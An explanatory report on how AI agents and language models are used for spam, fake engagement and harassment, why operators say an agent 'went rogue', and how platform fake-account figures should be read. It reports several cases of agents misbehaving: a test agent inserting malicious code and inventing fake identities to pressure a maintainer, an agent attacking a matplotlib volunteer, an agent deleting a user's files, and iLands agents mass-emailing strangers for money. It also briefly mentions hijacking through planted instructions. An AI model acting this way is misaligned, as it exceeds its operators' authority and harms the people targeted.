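# AI agents used for spam, fake engagement and harassment, and the claim that the agent malfunctioned

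## Agents, accounts and what "went rogue" can mean

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as posting or sending messages, over many steps with little or no human approval. The language model, the same kind of software behind chatbots like ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. A chatbot's user reads that text and takes any further action themselves, whereas an agent has additional software that carries out what the model writes.

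An agent works in a loop. The software gives the model a goal, notes from earlier sessions and a list of tools, which might include a web browser, a mailbox and a folder of files. The model writes a plan and requests one of the tools. The software carries out the request, for example by clicking a link or sending an email, and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next request. The loop runs until the model marks the job as finished or somebody stops it. A timer can also start the loop when nobody is at the keyboard.

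The scripted bots that social networks and ticket sites have dealt with for many years follow fixed rules, such as liking every post that contains a certain word or publishing a link once an hour. When such a bot sent ten thousand adverts, few people doubted that somebody wanted them sent. With an agent, the operator (the person who sets it up, gives it accounts and permissions, and can stop it) supplies an aim, and the model chooses the steps. If a step is objectionable, the operator can say that the agent acted against or beyond its instructions. That statement is a malfunction claim, popularly phrased as "it went rogue". Agents do take such steps. In February 2026, one published an attack on a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a plotting library for programmers.

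### What consumer agents can do

OpenClaw is free, open-source software that people run on their own hardware. According to Mazouchi's *OpenClaw*, a guide to its architecture, the developer Peter Steinberger started it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. Unlike most agents, which stop after one job, it keeps running. Its operator talks to it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or another messaging app, and chooses whether it uses a commercial language model or one that runs on the operator's own machine. freeCodeCamp's *How to build and secure a personal AI agent with OpenClaw* lists abilities that include opening web pages, filling in forms, reading documents and sending messages on the operator's behalf.

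Much of an OpenClaw agent's behaviour depends on a few configuration files, the standing plain-language text that sets out an agent's character, aims and limits. GitCode's *OpenClaw Overview* names one for the agent's persona, SOUL.md, and another for scheduled tasks, HEARTBEAT.md. The "heartbeat" is the timer. In an example from NoeticsTech's *OpenClaw Reference Guide*, the agent reads the day's calendar at seven, checks Slack for urgent messages and sends its operator a briefing, all without a prompt. How far an agent goes without asking depends on the operator's set-up, and operators misjudge that. One operator, Summer Yue of Meta, posted an account of an OpenClaw agent deleting files from her Mac after she had given it access to her email. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) retells the story.

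Nobody knows how many people run OpenClaw. It has no paid tier and by default collects no usage data beyond a version check, so there are no sales or activity figures. About 373,000 accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub had "starred" (bookmarked) the project by May 2026, but people can star a project without installing it.

Muse, which Meta launched in the United States in September 2026, requires much less of its operator. It runs on a virtual computer in Meta's cloud, is free for most uses and takes instructions in its own app or in WhatsApp. People choose which services to connect and how much access to give, such as whether Muse may only read email or also send it. Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its operator. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* reported that it can also build its own connections to services that have a public API (an interface for other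 programs).

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes two layers of control. Muse asks the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and a separate program called the Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse also shows its operator a full trail of what it has done and plans to do. Axios noted, however, that lower-risk tasks go ahead once the user has authorised them.

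OpenAI's Dots are the closest rival. A dot is an agent inside ChatGPT with its own cloud computer, and it can browse, send emails and make purchases, depending on the accounts its operator connects. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for people paying $100 a month or more. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI opened them to the $20 plan on 2 December. No public count of users has appeared. Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026). A dot with no assigned task looks for ways to be useful, but during that time it can only read from the connected apps, not send or change anything. Actions that could affect accounts or share information must first pass an automatic review, and a monitoring system can pause or stop the agent.

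Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that the operator approves every purchase a dot makes. For other actions, approval may depend on settings. ChatGPT's general controls for connected apps, described in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, range from "Always ask", under which ChatGPT asks even before reading, to "Always allow", which ends repeated prompts for supported actions on some personal accounts. OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" for actions that need extra safety review. So "the user approved it" can mean that someone read a particular email and pressed yes, or that they changed a setting weeks earlier and forgot about it.

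All of this comes from the companies' descriptions of their own products, or from reporters repeating them, and describes how the agents are supposed to behave. OpenAI warns that dots "can still make mistakes".

### Who controls what

An agent working in somebody's account involves at least three parties. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economic model of this arrangement, gives each a separate role. The user, here the operator, already has permission to act in the account by hand, and the agent, which does not own the account, gets its authority from that permission. The operator picks the goal, writes or accepts the standing instructions, connects the accounts and can withdraw access.

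The provider, the company that supplies the model or the agent product, controls what the agent can do and which checks it must pass. For example, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), some dots have been able to send text messages since late October, but only to their own operator. This limit removes one route to text-message spam, whatever the operator asks for. OpenClaw has no single provider, because the project supplies the agent software and another company supplies the model. If an operator runs the model at home, no company reviews anything between the instruction and the post.

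The platform is the site or service on which the agent acts, such as a social network, a marketplace or a code-hosting site. It can slow an account down, suspend it or forbid automation outright. Axios reports that Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Zhang and Xu see two kinds of motive for such bans. Automated use can strain a system, weaken the signals that reveal fraud and expose other people's data; it can also bypass the adverts and rankings that earn the platform money. A ban on agents is therefore poor evidence that agents deceive anyone. The platform generally sees the account's behaviour but not the conversation in which the operator set the goal.

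The target is the person who receives the messages or whom the posts are about. Zhang and Xu's model does not include the target as a player, but it counts harm to outsiders among the costs that the agent's provider does not fully bear. This is a fair picture of the target's position, since targets can block, report and complain but have none of the records that would show what happened.

Because so many parties share control of an agent, each can easily pass the blame to another. Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, calls this "accountability laundering". *‘Going rogue’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her describing a "shell game" in which the designer, deployer, business customer and end user can each claim that nobody knows yet who is responsible.

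### Automated, inauthentic, harmful

People use several terms in this field interchangeably, though their meanings differ. Inauthentic activity misleads others about who is acting, how many are acting or why. One form of it is fake engagement, which consists of votes, likes, follows, reviews or comments made to look like the independent reactions of real people. Spam is unwanted material sent or posted in bulk, usually to sell something or draw traffic. Harassment is conduct, usually repeated, that targets a particular person and that a reasonable person in the same position would find threatening, humiliating or seriously distressing. Platforms word their rules differently, but these definitions are sufficient here.

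None of the four depends on whether a machine wrote the message. Keverenge reported that Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so a user can copy a Dot into a thread and have it find a meeting time that suits everyone. If the address and signature show that an assistant is writing, everyone on the thread knows who is acting and for whom, so the exchange is automated but not inauthentic.

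If a man writes to a former colleague forty times in a weekend, under his own name and from his only account, to tell her that she deserves to lose her job, he is harassing her even though he has deceived nobody. It is still harassment if he has an agent write the messages and signs them as his own.

Spam is harder to define because there is no sharp line between it and ordinary business. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes among its everyday uses a dot that helps someone launch a side business and will then "keep looking for leads". Looking for potential customers is unobjectionable, but a dot could use much the same permissions to spam four thousand of them with unsolicited messages.

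### Five explanations for one bad act

Ahmed argues that the phrase "went rogue" suits technology companies, because human responsibility fades once the public believes that agents act on their own. He cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said of a recent case with Anthropic's agents that they "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". But in the same column, Ahmed reports a finding that doesn't fit that description well, from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. An agent under test tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, then created fake online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. According to the institute, the agent acted "without specific prompting".

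People disagree partly about what "told" means. If someone gives an agent a goal without specifying how to reach it, both "it only did what it was told" and "nobody told it to do that" are defensible. The institute's finding shows that an agent can create fake identities that nobody requested. But a single incident doesn't show how often that happens, and it isn't evidence that any particular operator who later makes the same claim is telling the truth.

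The phrase "went rogue" can cover a lot, as an invented case shows. Marta owns a bakery and uses an agent to manage its online presence. Eleven one-star reviews of the bakery across the road appear on a review site, each under a different name and each describing a food poisoning that never happened. The site traces the accounts to Marta's agent, and Marta says the agent went rogue.

The operator may have ordered or approved the act. If Marta typed the request herself, or if the agent drafted the reviews and asked for her approval and she gave it, her statement is false.

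Another possibility is that the set-up made the behaviour likely. Marta never mentioned the rival, but the instructions in her configuration file were to get the bakery to the top of the local rankings, do whatever that took and not bother her with questions. She had also given the agent the means to open new accounts. "I never told it to do that" is accurate, but it omits the instructions and access that made the behaviour likely.

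Perhaps Marta could not have foreseen what the agent did. She had asked it for polite replies to reviews on her own page and had left every approval prompt on, and nothing she knew or could reasonably have found out suggested that it would write fake reviews of somebody else. People who say "rogue" want their listeners to picture this version.

An outsider may have hijacked the agent by planting instructions in a customer message that led it to write the reviews. In that case, Marta is partly a victim, though one might still ask why an agent that reads strangers' messages had permission to open accounts.

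A human may also have written the reviews and posed as the agent. In that case, Marta's brother wrote all eleven by hand, from accounts the agent normally uses, and the family finds it convenient to blame the software.

These five mornings look identical to the baker across the road. Telling them apart requires the audit log, a record of the agent's instructions, permissions and actions, which Marta or her provider holds. More than one explanation can apply, since a careless set-up makes a hijacking easier. Each published incident also shifts the line between a set-up that made the act likely and an act that nobody could foresee. An operator who gives a coding agent free rein after the institute's report can less credibly claim to be surprised by fake identities than one who did so the year before.

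Whether Marta's claim that "the agent did it" is true and whether it excuses her are therefore separate questions. The claim may be true and still not excuse her, as with the careless configuration file. Legislators have begun to separate the two questions as well. California's AB 316 bars defendants in civil cases from using the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, whether or not it did.

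## How agents produce spam and fake engagement

Axios (2026) dates the spam economy to the beginnings of the internet, more than three decades ago, and the work has hardly changed since. A spammer needs accounts to post from, a story about who owns them, things to post, a schedule, a way to handle replies, and a way to turn this into money or influence. Scripted bots did some of these jobs well and others very badly, and language models mostly help with the ones they did badly.

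### Accounts and personas

A script that registers accounts repeats fixed steps, so if the site redesigns its form or adds a question, the script fails until a programmer repairs it. An agent reads the page each time and can often work out what a new field is for, which should make waves of fake registrations larger and harder to stop.

Volunteers on Mastodon, a social network made up of many independently run servers, reported waves of bulk sign-ups in late summer 2026. On 30 August, Szell (2026) wrote that attempted sign-ups on the server datasci.social had risen by more than 1,000% in a few weeks. He blamed AI bots but did not explain how he could tell them from ordinary bots. Two weeks later, *“Boom Protocol” Spam* (2026), a notice from IFTAS, an organisation that supports moderators, described another wave in which every countermeasure worked only briefly. An agent might adapt like that,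 but so might a person who kept editing a script, and the administrator whom IFTAS quoted thought a person was responsible.

The evidence is firmer that people use models to build conventional scripted bots. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), one influence operation asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social networks. If the operation used the code, the platforms were dealing with an ordinary script that a model had written.

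Each fake account needs a persona. Scripted bots often had only a name and a photograph, because a person had to invent any further details and keep them consistent. A model can write a full biography in seconds and stick to it as long as the software keeps supplying the same notes. The operation in OpenAI's June report used fake American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. In an earlier case, which OpenAI calls STORM-2035, accounts posing as Latinos praised Iran's military strength.

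Elaborate personas are not new, however. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists* mentions "Alice Donovan", a fictitious journalist whom a Russian campaign created in 2017. Somebody had to write Donovan's articles in passable English, and a model saves that labour.

### Text, timing and replies

Filters can easily recognise an advert that is sent ten thousand times. Some spammers responded with "litspam", which Scientific American's *Spam*, an excerpt from a history of the subject, describes as literary texts cut up and reassembled to exploit weaknesses in the filters. Litspam could fool software, but no reader would have mistaken it for a letter.

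A model can write ten thousand coherent messages, each different and tailored to its recipient. In *Laying it on thick*, Sloan (2026) noted a sharp increase in promotional emails like this. He thought the instruction behind them was roughly to find 500 writers and YouTubers, write a customised email to each and send it from the user's own account. The projects they promoted were often small web apps or creative hobbies. Sloan found these emails worse than an identical message sent to everyone, because the interest they express in the recipient's work is fake.

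A script posts at set hours or when a keyword appears. A timer can start an agent just as regularly, but the model then decides whether to act, so its activity can follow the news or a stranger's latest comment. Published reports contain too little about this stage to support a claim that agents have transformed it.

A scripted bot picks its replies from prepared answers, and an unexpected question usually exposes it. AI agents can instead research a person and write to them individually. After the developer of the database program DB Pro mentioned his product in a forum thread with more than a thousand comments, two agents found the comment, read his website, located his email address and wrote to him. One named his competitors and offered to research them; the other criticised his pricing and offered help with marketing. A person could have done all of this, but probably wouldn't have bothered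 for such a small prospect.

The flirtatious accounts on X that promote pages on OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for adult content, are a less certain case. The developer Álvaro Martínez Majado talked to several of them and gave his evidence to the security company Malwarebytes. *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human* (Arntz, 2026) reports that the accounts opened with similar lines, asked much the same questions about where he lived and what he did for work, and claimed to live in his city. A simple script would be enough to explain this much.

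Majado then sent one of the accounts a message in hexadecimal, a code that replaces each letter with a pair of digits or letters. The message told the account to reply with only the word "Pineapple", and it did. Few people can read hexadecimal by eye, and nobody is likely to have prepared a flirtatious reply to it. A language model would decode it easily, but a curious human operator could also have pasted it into a decoder. Arntz says the test does not establish which technology the accounts used.

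Even if a model wrote the replies, that would not make the accounts agents in the full sense. They kept returning to the same sequence of questions, which suggests that somebody fixed the steps in advance and left only the wording open. The difference hardly matters to the man receiving the replies, but it matters for a malfunction claim, because an operator who wrote the sequence can't plausibly blame the software for following it.

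### Payoff

Spammers still want higher search rankings, sales, advertising income, followers or political reach, and they get them in much the same ways as before. Tom's Guide's *The internet is dying* reports on a network of more than 200 websites full of AI-generated articles, which researchers believe exists purely to capture advertising revenue. The adverts beside an article earn money whether a person or an AI wrote it.

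Fake engagement serves these ends because platforms tend to recommend whatever others appear to like, and people tend to trust it. Scripts have always been able to add likes and follows, which need no text, but they could not produce a believable conversation. One network that OpenAI investigated used ChatGPT to write many of the comments under its own posts. Two of its TikTok videos collected 25,000 likes between them, and posts from its main X account typically got around 10,000 views. OpenAI's investigators could see the operators' use of ChatGPT but did not know how much of the audience was real, and OpenAI warned that the likes and views might be as fake as the comments.

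### What 10,000 comments cost

The saving is largest on the text itself. Suppose somebody wants 10,000 different comments of about 40 words, each replying to a different post. Providers usually charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than the average word. If each comment uses 500 tokens, mostly for the instructions and the post the model reads, the whole job uses 5 million tokens and costs $5 for every dollar the provider charges per million.

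A person who needs two minutes per comment would take about 333 hours to write 10,000 comments. At an assumed wage of $3 an hour, that would cost $1,000, while a model at an assumed price of $3 per million tokens would write them for $15. Real prices and wages vary widely, but the model would still be cheaper under most other assumptions. Even at $1 an hour, the person would be cheaper only if the model cost more than about $67 per million tokens.

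That $15 pays only for text. An agent that looks for suitable posts, reads around them and decides what to say uses far more computing. Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, a service that hosts AI agents, said in a statement reposted by Smith (2026) that the average agent uses about 230 iLands "tokens" a day. These are the company's own currency, not the units of text above, and 1,000 of them represent roughly $1 of computing, so the average agent uses about 23 cents' worth a day.

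If such an agent wrote ten comments a day, 10,000 comments would cost $230. At two a day, they would cost $1,150, which is more than the person would cost. The comparison is rough because Tang's average includes agents that make videos and games. Still, it suggests that a spammer who just wants volume has little reason to use an agent when a model and a simple script will do. Agents make more sense when each message needs research, as with the emails to DB Pro.

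These sums don't include the cost of the accounts. Platforms commonly ask new members for a working email address or phone number, and many also count the accounts that share a network address, the number that identifies an internet connection. However many comments a model writes, someone still has to pay for phone numbers and connections, and pay again whenever the platform bans the accounts that used them.

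Suppose each account costs a dollar to set up and lasts for 20 comments. The job then needs 500 accounts, which cost $500. Using a model instead of a paid commenter makes the text almost free, but it cuts the total only by about two-thirds, from $1,500 to $515. Accounts make up nearly all of the remaining cost, and a platform can raise that cost by banning them sooner.

### Digg's two months

Digg, a site where members post links and vote on them, was popular in the 2000s. Its new owners opened a public test version (beta) in January 2026 and closed it in March. Messina's *Digg shuts down again* quotes the company's explanation that spammers noticed almost immediately that Digg "still carried meaningful Google link authority". Search engines rank a page partly by the links that lead to it, and a link from a long-established site can count for more. A spammer could therefore hope to profit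 from a link on Digg even if no member clicked it.

Digg said the spam arrived within hours of the launch. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts, built its own detection tools and bought others, but said that "none of it was enough". Its managers concluded that they could no longer trust the votes and comments, and that a site built on voting could not work without that trust.

There is little reason to doubt that Digg had a serious spam problem, but it is unclear how much of it came from agents. The company blamed "sophisticated AI agents and automated accounts" together, and its figure for bans does not separate them. Scripts have also long been able to post links to raise a search ranking. The OECD's *AI Bots Force Digg to Shut Down Open Beta and Downsize Team*, an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, lists the closure as harm from an AI system, but the entry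 is a machine-written summary of press coverage and adds no independent evidence.

Some of the accounts Digg banned may not have been bots. In a reply to Messina, a user called Nika complained that LinkedIn had restricted their account twice in a week, apparently because they typed comments by hand too quickly. The total number of bans doesn't show whether Digg's tools made the same mistake.

It is also unclear whether bots were the only reason the site closed. In the same statement, Digg gave as a second reason that it had underestimated how attached people were to the communities they already had. "Network effects aren't just a moat, they're a wall", it said, meaning that people stay where everyone else already is. Another person who replied to Messina had signed up about three days earlier and set reminders to come back, but Digg was gone by the time the first one went off. This is only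 one anecdote, but if other new members also needed reminders to return, Digg had a problem that filtering spam would not have fixed.

Adam Lasnik, Google's former "Search Evangelist", questioned the first reason as well. Websites can add a "nofollow" tag to links to request that search engines not count them, and Lasnik thought this would have basically solved the problem. He may be right about the motive for posting links, but the tag would not have removed the votes and comments, and spammers who automate their work don't necessarily check whether it is still profitable.

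The two reasons probably made each other worse. Five hundred fake votes would have little effect on a very large site but could decide what reaches the front page of a site with a few thousand active members. If junk then fills the front page, fewer people return, and the fake votes count for even more. Bots were plausibly one cause of Digg's closure, but the company did not show that AI agents destroyed a site that was otherwise doing well.

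### iLands and the forty emails

Nobody disputes that agents were involved in the case of iLands, a service where people set up agents that look for paid work on the internet. In *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Ernie Smith, who writes the newsletter Tedium, reports receiving more than a dozen messages from these agents in three days. One agent, which called itself Leo Ashford, pointed out that a poem on his website's "404" error page repeats a myth about the number's origin, then offered its services as a researcher. The agents usually asked for about $25. Smith, a freelance writer, was not pleased that they were competing for his work.

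Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, collected other offers, including a $20 fact-check and a paid explanation of what an AI agent is. Jeff Sebo of New York University, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, told Koebler that about 40 emails had arrived in roughly a week. Nearly all began by mentioning Sebo's research, and most asked for money in some way.

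Tang apologised to Sebo and said that the company's review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. It may well be true that nobody ordered them, but the statement leaves out how iLands works. According to Tang's figures, a new agent starts with between 3,000 and 10,000 of the company's tokens and uses about 230 a day, which is enough for two to six weeks. When the balance reaches zero, the agent goes into a recoverable state that Tang calls "Deep Rest". An agent in this position needs income, and one that can send email will predictably write to strangers and ask for it. Of the five explanations for a bad act, the best fit is that the set-up made it likely.

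The incentive was not yet very harsh. Tang counted only 173 agents in Deep Rest out of more than 27,000, and said iLands was covering much of the cost. The greater problem may have been that the agents didn't coordinate. One polite email to a professor does little harm, but dozens of agents independently picked the same professor. Tang said the company was working on ways to stop agents from contacting the same people and to limit how often they could write. Koebler confirmed that it had already added an unsubscribe link.

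Most of this was spam but not inauthentic activity. The agents that wrote to Smith and DB Pro said they were AI, whatever names they used. The security expert Bruce Schneier received a similar message from outside iLands. He writes in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* that the sender described itself as an AI agent with a digital wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to raise that to $10. It said its operator had forbidden it to forge documents or claim to be human. If the email is accurate, the operator thought more carefully about deception than about the people the agent would bother.

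iLands agents may also have signed up for social networks in bulk, but this is much less certain. On 14 September a Mastodon moderator who posts as Managing Barista and Janitor (2026) connected a wave of sign-up spam on other servers with Smith's article. But the article is about email, and the moderator's own server had escaped the wave because its staff approve each newcomer by hand. The link is therefore second-hand, and someone else could have made the registrations.

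### The "false front" comments

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which describes two covert political campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran. According to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026), the Iranian campaign's operators used ChatGPT to produce dozens of batches of hostile replies to posts by Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster critical of the government in Tehran. Other comments portrayed the United States as an aggressor or promoted articles that the operators had planted.

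These articles were the campaign's main product. The operators invented seven Western journalists, asked ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft emails to editors, and got nearly 100 pieces into small and medium-sized outlets. One outlet, Middle East Monitor, which has nearly two million Facebook followers, published at least 21 of the pieces.

OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns on the six-point Breakout Scale. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the planted articles reached Category 4. The comments drew little engagement and reached only Category 2, which OpenAI uses for activity on several platforms with little sign that real people took it up.

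Other mass commenting has also drawn little engagement. OpenAI traced thousands of comments by an earlier network on TikTok and Facebook, and most had received no replies, likes or shares. Typical posts by STORM-2035 had 150 to 350 views and no likes. The Russian campaign in the October report had the highest rating, Category 5, but in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using ChatGPT to create campaign material. They mainly used it to write reports to a superior.

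The operators may have kept producing comments that nobody read because a client was paying for them. OpenAI thought the Iranian activity looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for hire, though it couldn't identify the firm. According to The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI also believed that the operators of both campaigns used deceitful methods to exaggerate their own effectiveness. A contractor can include 5,000 comments in a progress report whether or not they persuaded anybody.

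OpenAI could see the operators' requests, so there is no doubt that a language model wrote the comments. There is no comparable evidence that the operators used an agent. People asked for replies in batches, and none of the published descriptions indicate that software chose the targets or ran the accounts by itself. OpenAI judged that both operations closely resembled operations from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier.

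### Ordinary users and organised operations

Most of the published evidence concerns organised operations. OpenAI alone has exposed 30 covert influence campaigns in two and a half years, and its reports also cover commercial work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes comment spamming that apparently came from the Philippines. OpenAI attributed it to a commercial marketing firm, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). The 200 advertising sites and the accounts on X seem to belong in this group too, as do at least some of Digg's spammers.

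That balance partly reflects what gets investigated and published. Providers and security companies search for networks because a network leaves patterns and makes a publishable case. They have much less reason to write up a hobbyist who sent 500 emails about a new app, so the evidence for such misuse comes largely from complaints by recipients such as Sloan. Providers also see only how people use their own models, not the models people run at home.

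The hobbyist has one clear advantage over the professional spammer, a genuine account. An agent that writes from its operator's own mailbox needs no rented phone number or invented persona, so it involves little of the expense and effort that still limit organised spam. The operator risks losing the account, but may not think of that before approving the agent's actions.

Agents appear mainly in the evidence about individuals. The organised campaigns in OpenAI's reports used the model largely to write, translate and program, while people decided what to post and where. But in the emails from iLands and those in Schneier's inbox, the software apparently chose whom to contact and what to offer. A firm that sells comments by the thousand could hardly tell its client, or a court, that the comments were an accident. Someone who gave one agent a mailbox and a vague instruction to cover its own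 costs can much more easily say, and perhaps even believe, that its emails were an accident.

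## What platforms' own figures show

Complaints from recipients and reports on exposed campaigns show that people use language models, and sometimes agents, for spam and fake engagement, but they can't show how common this is. Platforms are better placed to measure that because they see every account, and several publish totals. According to Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), a filing under the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, Facebook acted on 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion, or about 12 million a day, in the fourth.

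The total includes accounts run by people and does not separate AI agents from other automation. Most of the accounts may also never have reached a user, so the total does not measure how many bots or AI agents are active on Facebook.

### What goes into the totals

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* counts as fake both accounts created to break the rules and personal profiles for a business, an organisation or a "non-human entity, such as a pet". A pet's profile can therefore add as much to the total as a spammer's account. Meta notes that many fake accounts belong to financially motivated spam campaigns, but does not give a proportion.

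Facebook's reported total of fake accounts includes only those it detects after they are created, not the sign-ups it blocks. Meta says it blocks millions of attempts every day and detects millions more accounts after they are created, often within minutes. If Facebook's filters caught every fake account at registration, the reported total would drop to zero.

TikTok's American business, which has had separate management since January 2026, publishes figures for both the accounts it removes and those it stops from being created. Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data*, reports that it removed 14.6 million fake accounts between April and June and prevented the creation of another 64.8 million spam accounts. A comparison with Facebook would have to use only the 14.6 million.

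The same report lists 781.4 million fake followers removed and 403.2 million fake follow requests prevented. These figures count follows rather than accounts. One account that follows 500 people counts as 500 fake followers, so a few million accounts could easily produce hundreds of millions. Follower counts are closer to what buyers of fake engagement pay for, but they are a poor measure of how many people or programs are behind it.

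Hutchinson notes that the American figures rose significantly from the previous quarter, and that either more spammers were targeting TikTok or its detection had improved. Earlier in the year, TikTok's worldwide removals fell, from 147.7 million fake accounts in the fourth quarter of 2025 to just over 86 million in the first quarter of 2026. That was also the first quarter for which the American business issued its own report. If the worldwide total no longer includes the United States, that change explains some of the fall.

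LinkedIn reported a "significant jump" in enforcement against inauthentic activity in the EU in the first half of 2026, according to *LinkedIn increases push against inauthentic activity* (Hutchinson, 2026), which describes the targets as automated and AI-generated comments and profiles. That description refers to AI more directly than Facebook's definition does, but it groups AI-generated content with automated activity, which may not involve AI. A script that posts "Congratulations!" under every job announcement uses no AI, while a sales manager might have a chatbot write her comments and paste them in herself.

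LinkedIn's figures also show that the percentage of fake accounts depends on which members are counted. LinkedIn has 1.3 billion members worldwide, but Hutchinson calculates that only about 30% of its EU members, or 56.5 million people, are active. A million active fake accounts would be 1.8% of active EU members but only about 0.5% of all EU members.

### Why removals can rise while prevalence falls

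Prevalence is the estimated share of active accounts that are fake. Facebook measures it among its monthly users in a given period, according to a statement quoted by Social Media Today. Removals are totalled over a whole quarter, whereas prevalence covers only the fake accounts that were not caught and are still in use.

Facebook (2019) gave an example of how much removal totals and prevalence can differ. If a spammer tries to create 1,000,000 accounts quickly from a single network address, Facebook spots them and removes them almost at once. The removal total rises by a million, but prevalence doesn't change because Facebook never considered the accounts active. The company conceded that unsophisticated attacks like this "can totally dominate our numbers" although they pose little risk to users.

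An invented site with 950,000 genuine users shows the effect over three quarters.

| | Fake accounts removed | Fake accounts still active | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 150,000 | 50,000 | 5.0% |
| Summer | 1,160,000 | 40,000 | 4.0% |
| Autumn | 120,000 | 70,000 | 6.9% |

Suppose that in summer one clumsy spammer registers a million accounts in an afternoon, and the site removes them all within minutes. The site also removes 160,000 ordinary fake accounts, slightly more than the number of new ones, so users are slightly less likely to meet one than before. Its press office could still announce a nearly eightfold increase in removals, and a newspaper could report the same figure as an explosion of bots. In autumn a more skilful spammer replaces the clumsy one, and removals fall by 90% even though the site's spam problem gets worse.

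Facebook's figures moved in opposite directions at least once in 2025. The figures for the first half of the year come from an earlier Meta filing under the same EU code.

| Quarter of 2025 | Fake accounts Facebook acted on | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 billion | 3% of monthly active users |
| Second | 687 million | 4% of monthly active users |
| Third | 692 million | 4% of daily active people |
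| Fourth | 1.1 billion | 5% of daily active people |

Removals fell by almost a third between the first and second quarters, while the estimated share of fakes rose. Both rose between the third and fourth quarters. The changes in the share may be smaller than they look, because Meta rounds to whole percentages, so a move from 3.4% to 3.6% would appear as a move from 3% to 4%.

The denominator also changed halfway through the year, from Facebook's monthly users to its daily users. This matters more for automated accounts than for most. Suppose a site has 1,000 genuine users, 600 of whom log in each day, and 50 fake accounts. Measured by the month, 4.8% of active accounts are fake. If software runs all 50 every day, the daily figure is 7.7%. If their owners use each account only one day in ten, it is 0.8%. The similar figures for the second and third quarters therefore don't show that the number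 of fakes held steady.

Outsiders also can't easily convert the percentages into numbers of accounts, because Meta no longer publishes Facebook's monthly user count. If Facebook had 2 billion daily users and 5% were fake, 100 million fake accounts would be in use on a typical day. That would be far fewer than the 1.1 billion Facebook removed in the quarter, but much more worrying because those accounts would still be operating.

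The longer series is another reason not to treat removals as a measure of AI misuse. PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* (2026) reproduces yearly totals that VAB, an American trade body for video advertising, collected from Meta's data. Facebook acted on 6.5 billion fake accounts in 2019 and 6.5 billion again in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, the total fell to 2.62 billion. It was 4.33 billion in 2024 and 3.5 billion in 2025. The fall is weak evidence that chatbots reduced spam on Facebook, and a rise would have been equally weak evidence that they increased it.

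VAB argues that Facebook should have banned many more accounts, since Meta reportedly lets advertisers accumulate 8 to 32 strikes for financial fraud before it bans them. VAB's members compete with Meta for advertising money, as PPC Land points out. The argument also treats fraud and fake accounts as the same problem, although a company can harm customers by cheating them from a real account under its own registered name.

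### How firm the estimates are

Prevalence is the more useful of the two measures, but it is an estimate. A platform can't inspect every account closely, so it typically takes a sample of active ones, labels each as genuine or fake, and applies the result to the whole site. The estimate depends on how accurately the platform labels the accounts in the sample.

Meta has reported a case in which a change in how reviewers labelled content altered a prevalence estimate, though for nudity rather than fake accounts. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rises from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of content views. Meta attributed the rise to improvements in its reviewers' training and the way they worked, so Instagram may have contained no more of this content than before. Meta also said that it was beginning to use AI to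 measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this, so future changes could also come from the new method.

Fake accounts are also harder to measure because a persona that fools the reviewer is counted in the sample as a genuine person. Better fakes could therefore lower the measured prevalence. Reviewers may have technical data that ordinary users lack, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

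An outside auditor examined Meta's controls and calculations for the end of 2021. In its opinion, included in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the auditor warned that choosing between acceptable techniques "can result in materially different measurements". An audit of this kind can establish that Meta followed its stated method, but not that a different reasonable method would have given 5%.

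Some removals are mistakes, because a platform can take a person for a bot, as Digg may have done. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that automated moderation has deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake. How common such mistakes seem depends on which measure Meta uses. In March it said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of the year put "enforcement precision" at around 91% on Facebook. Precision normally means the share of actions that were correct, so about 9% of actions would have been mistakes.

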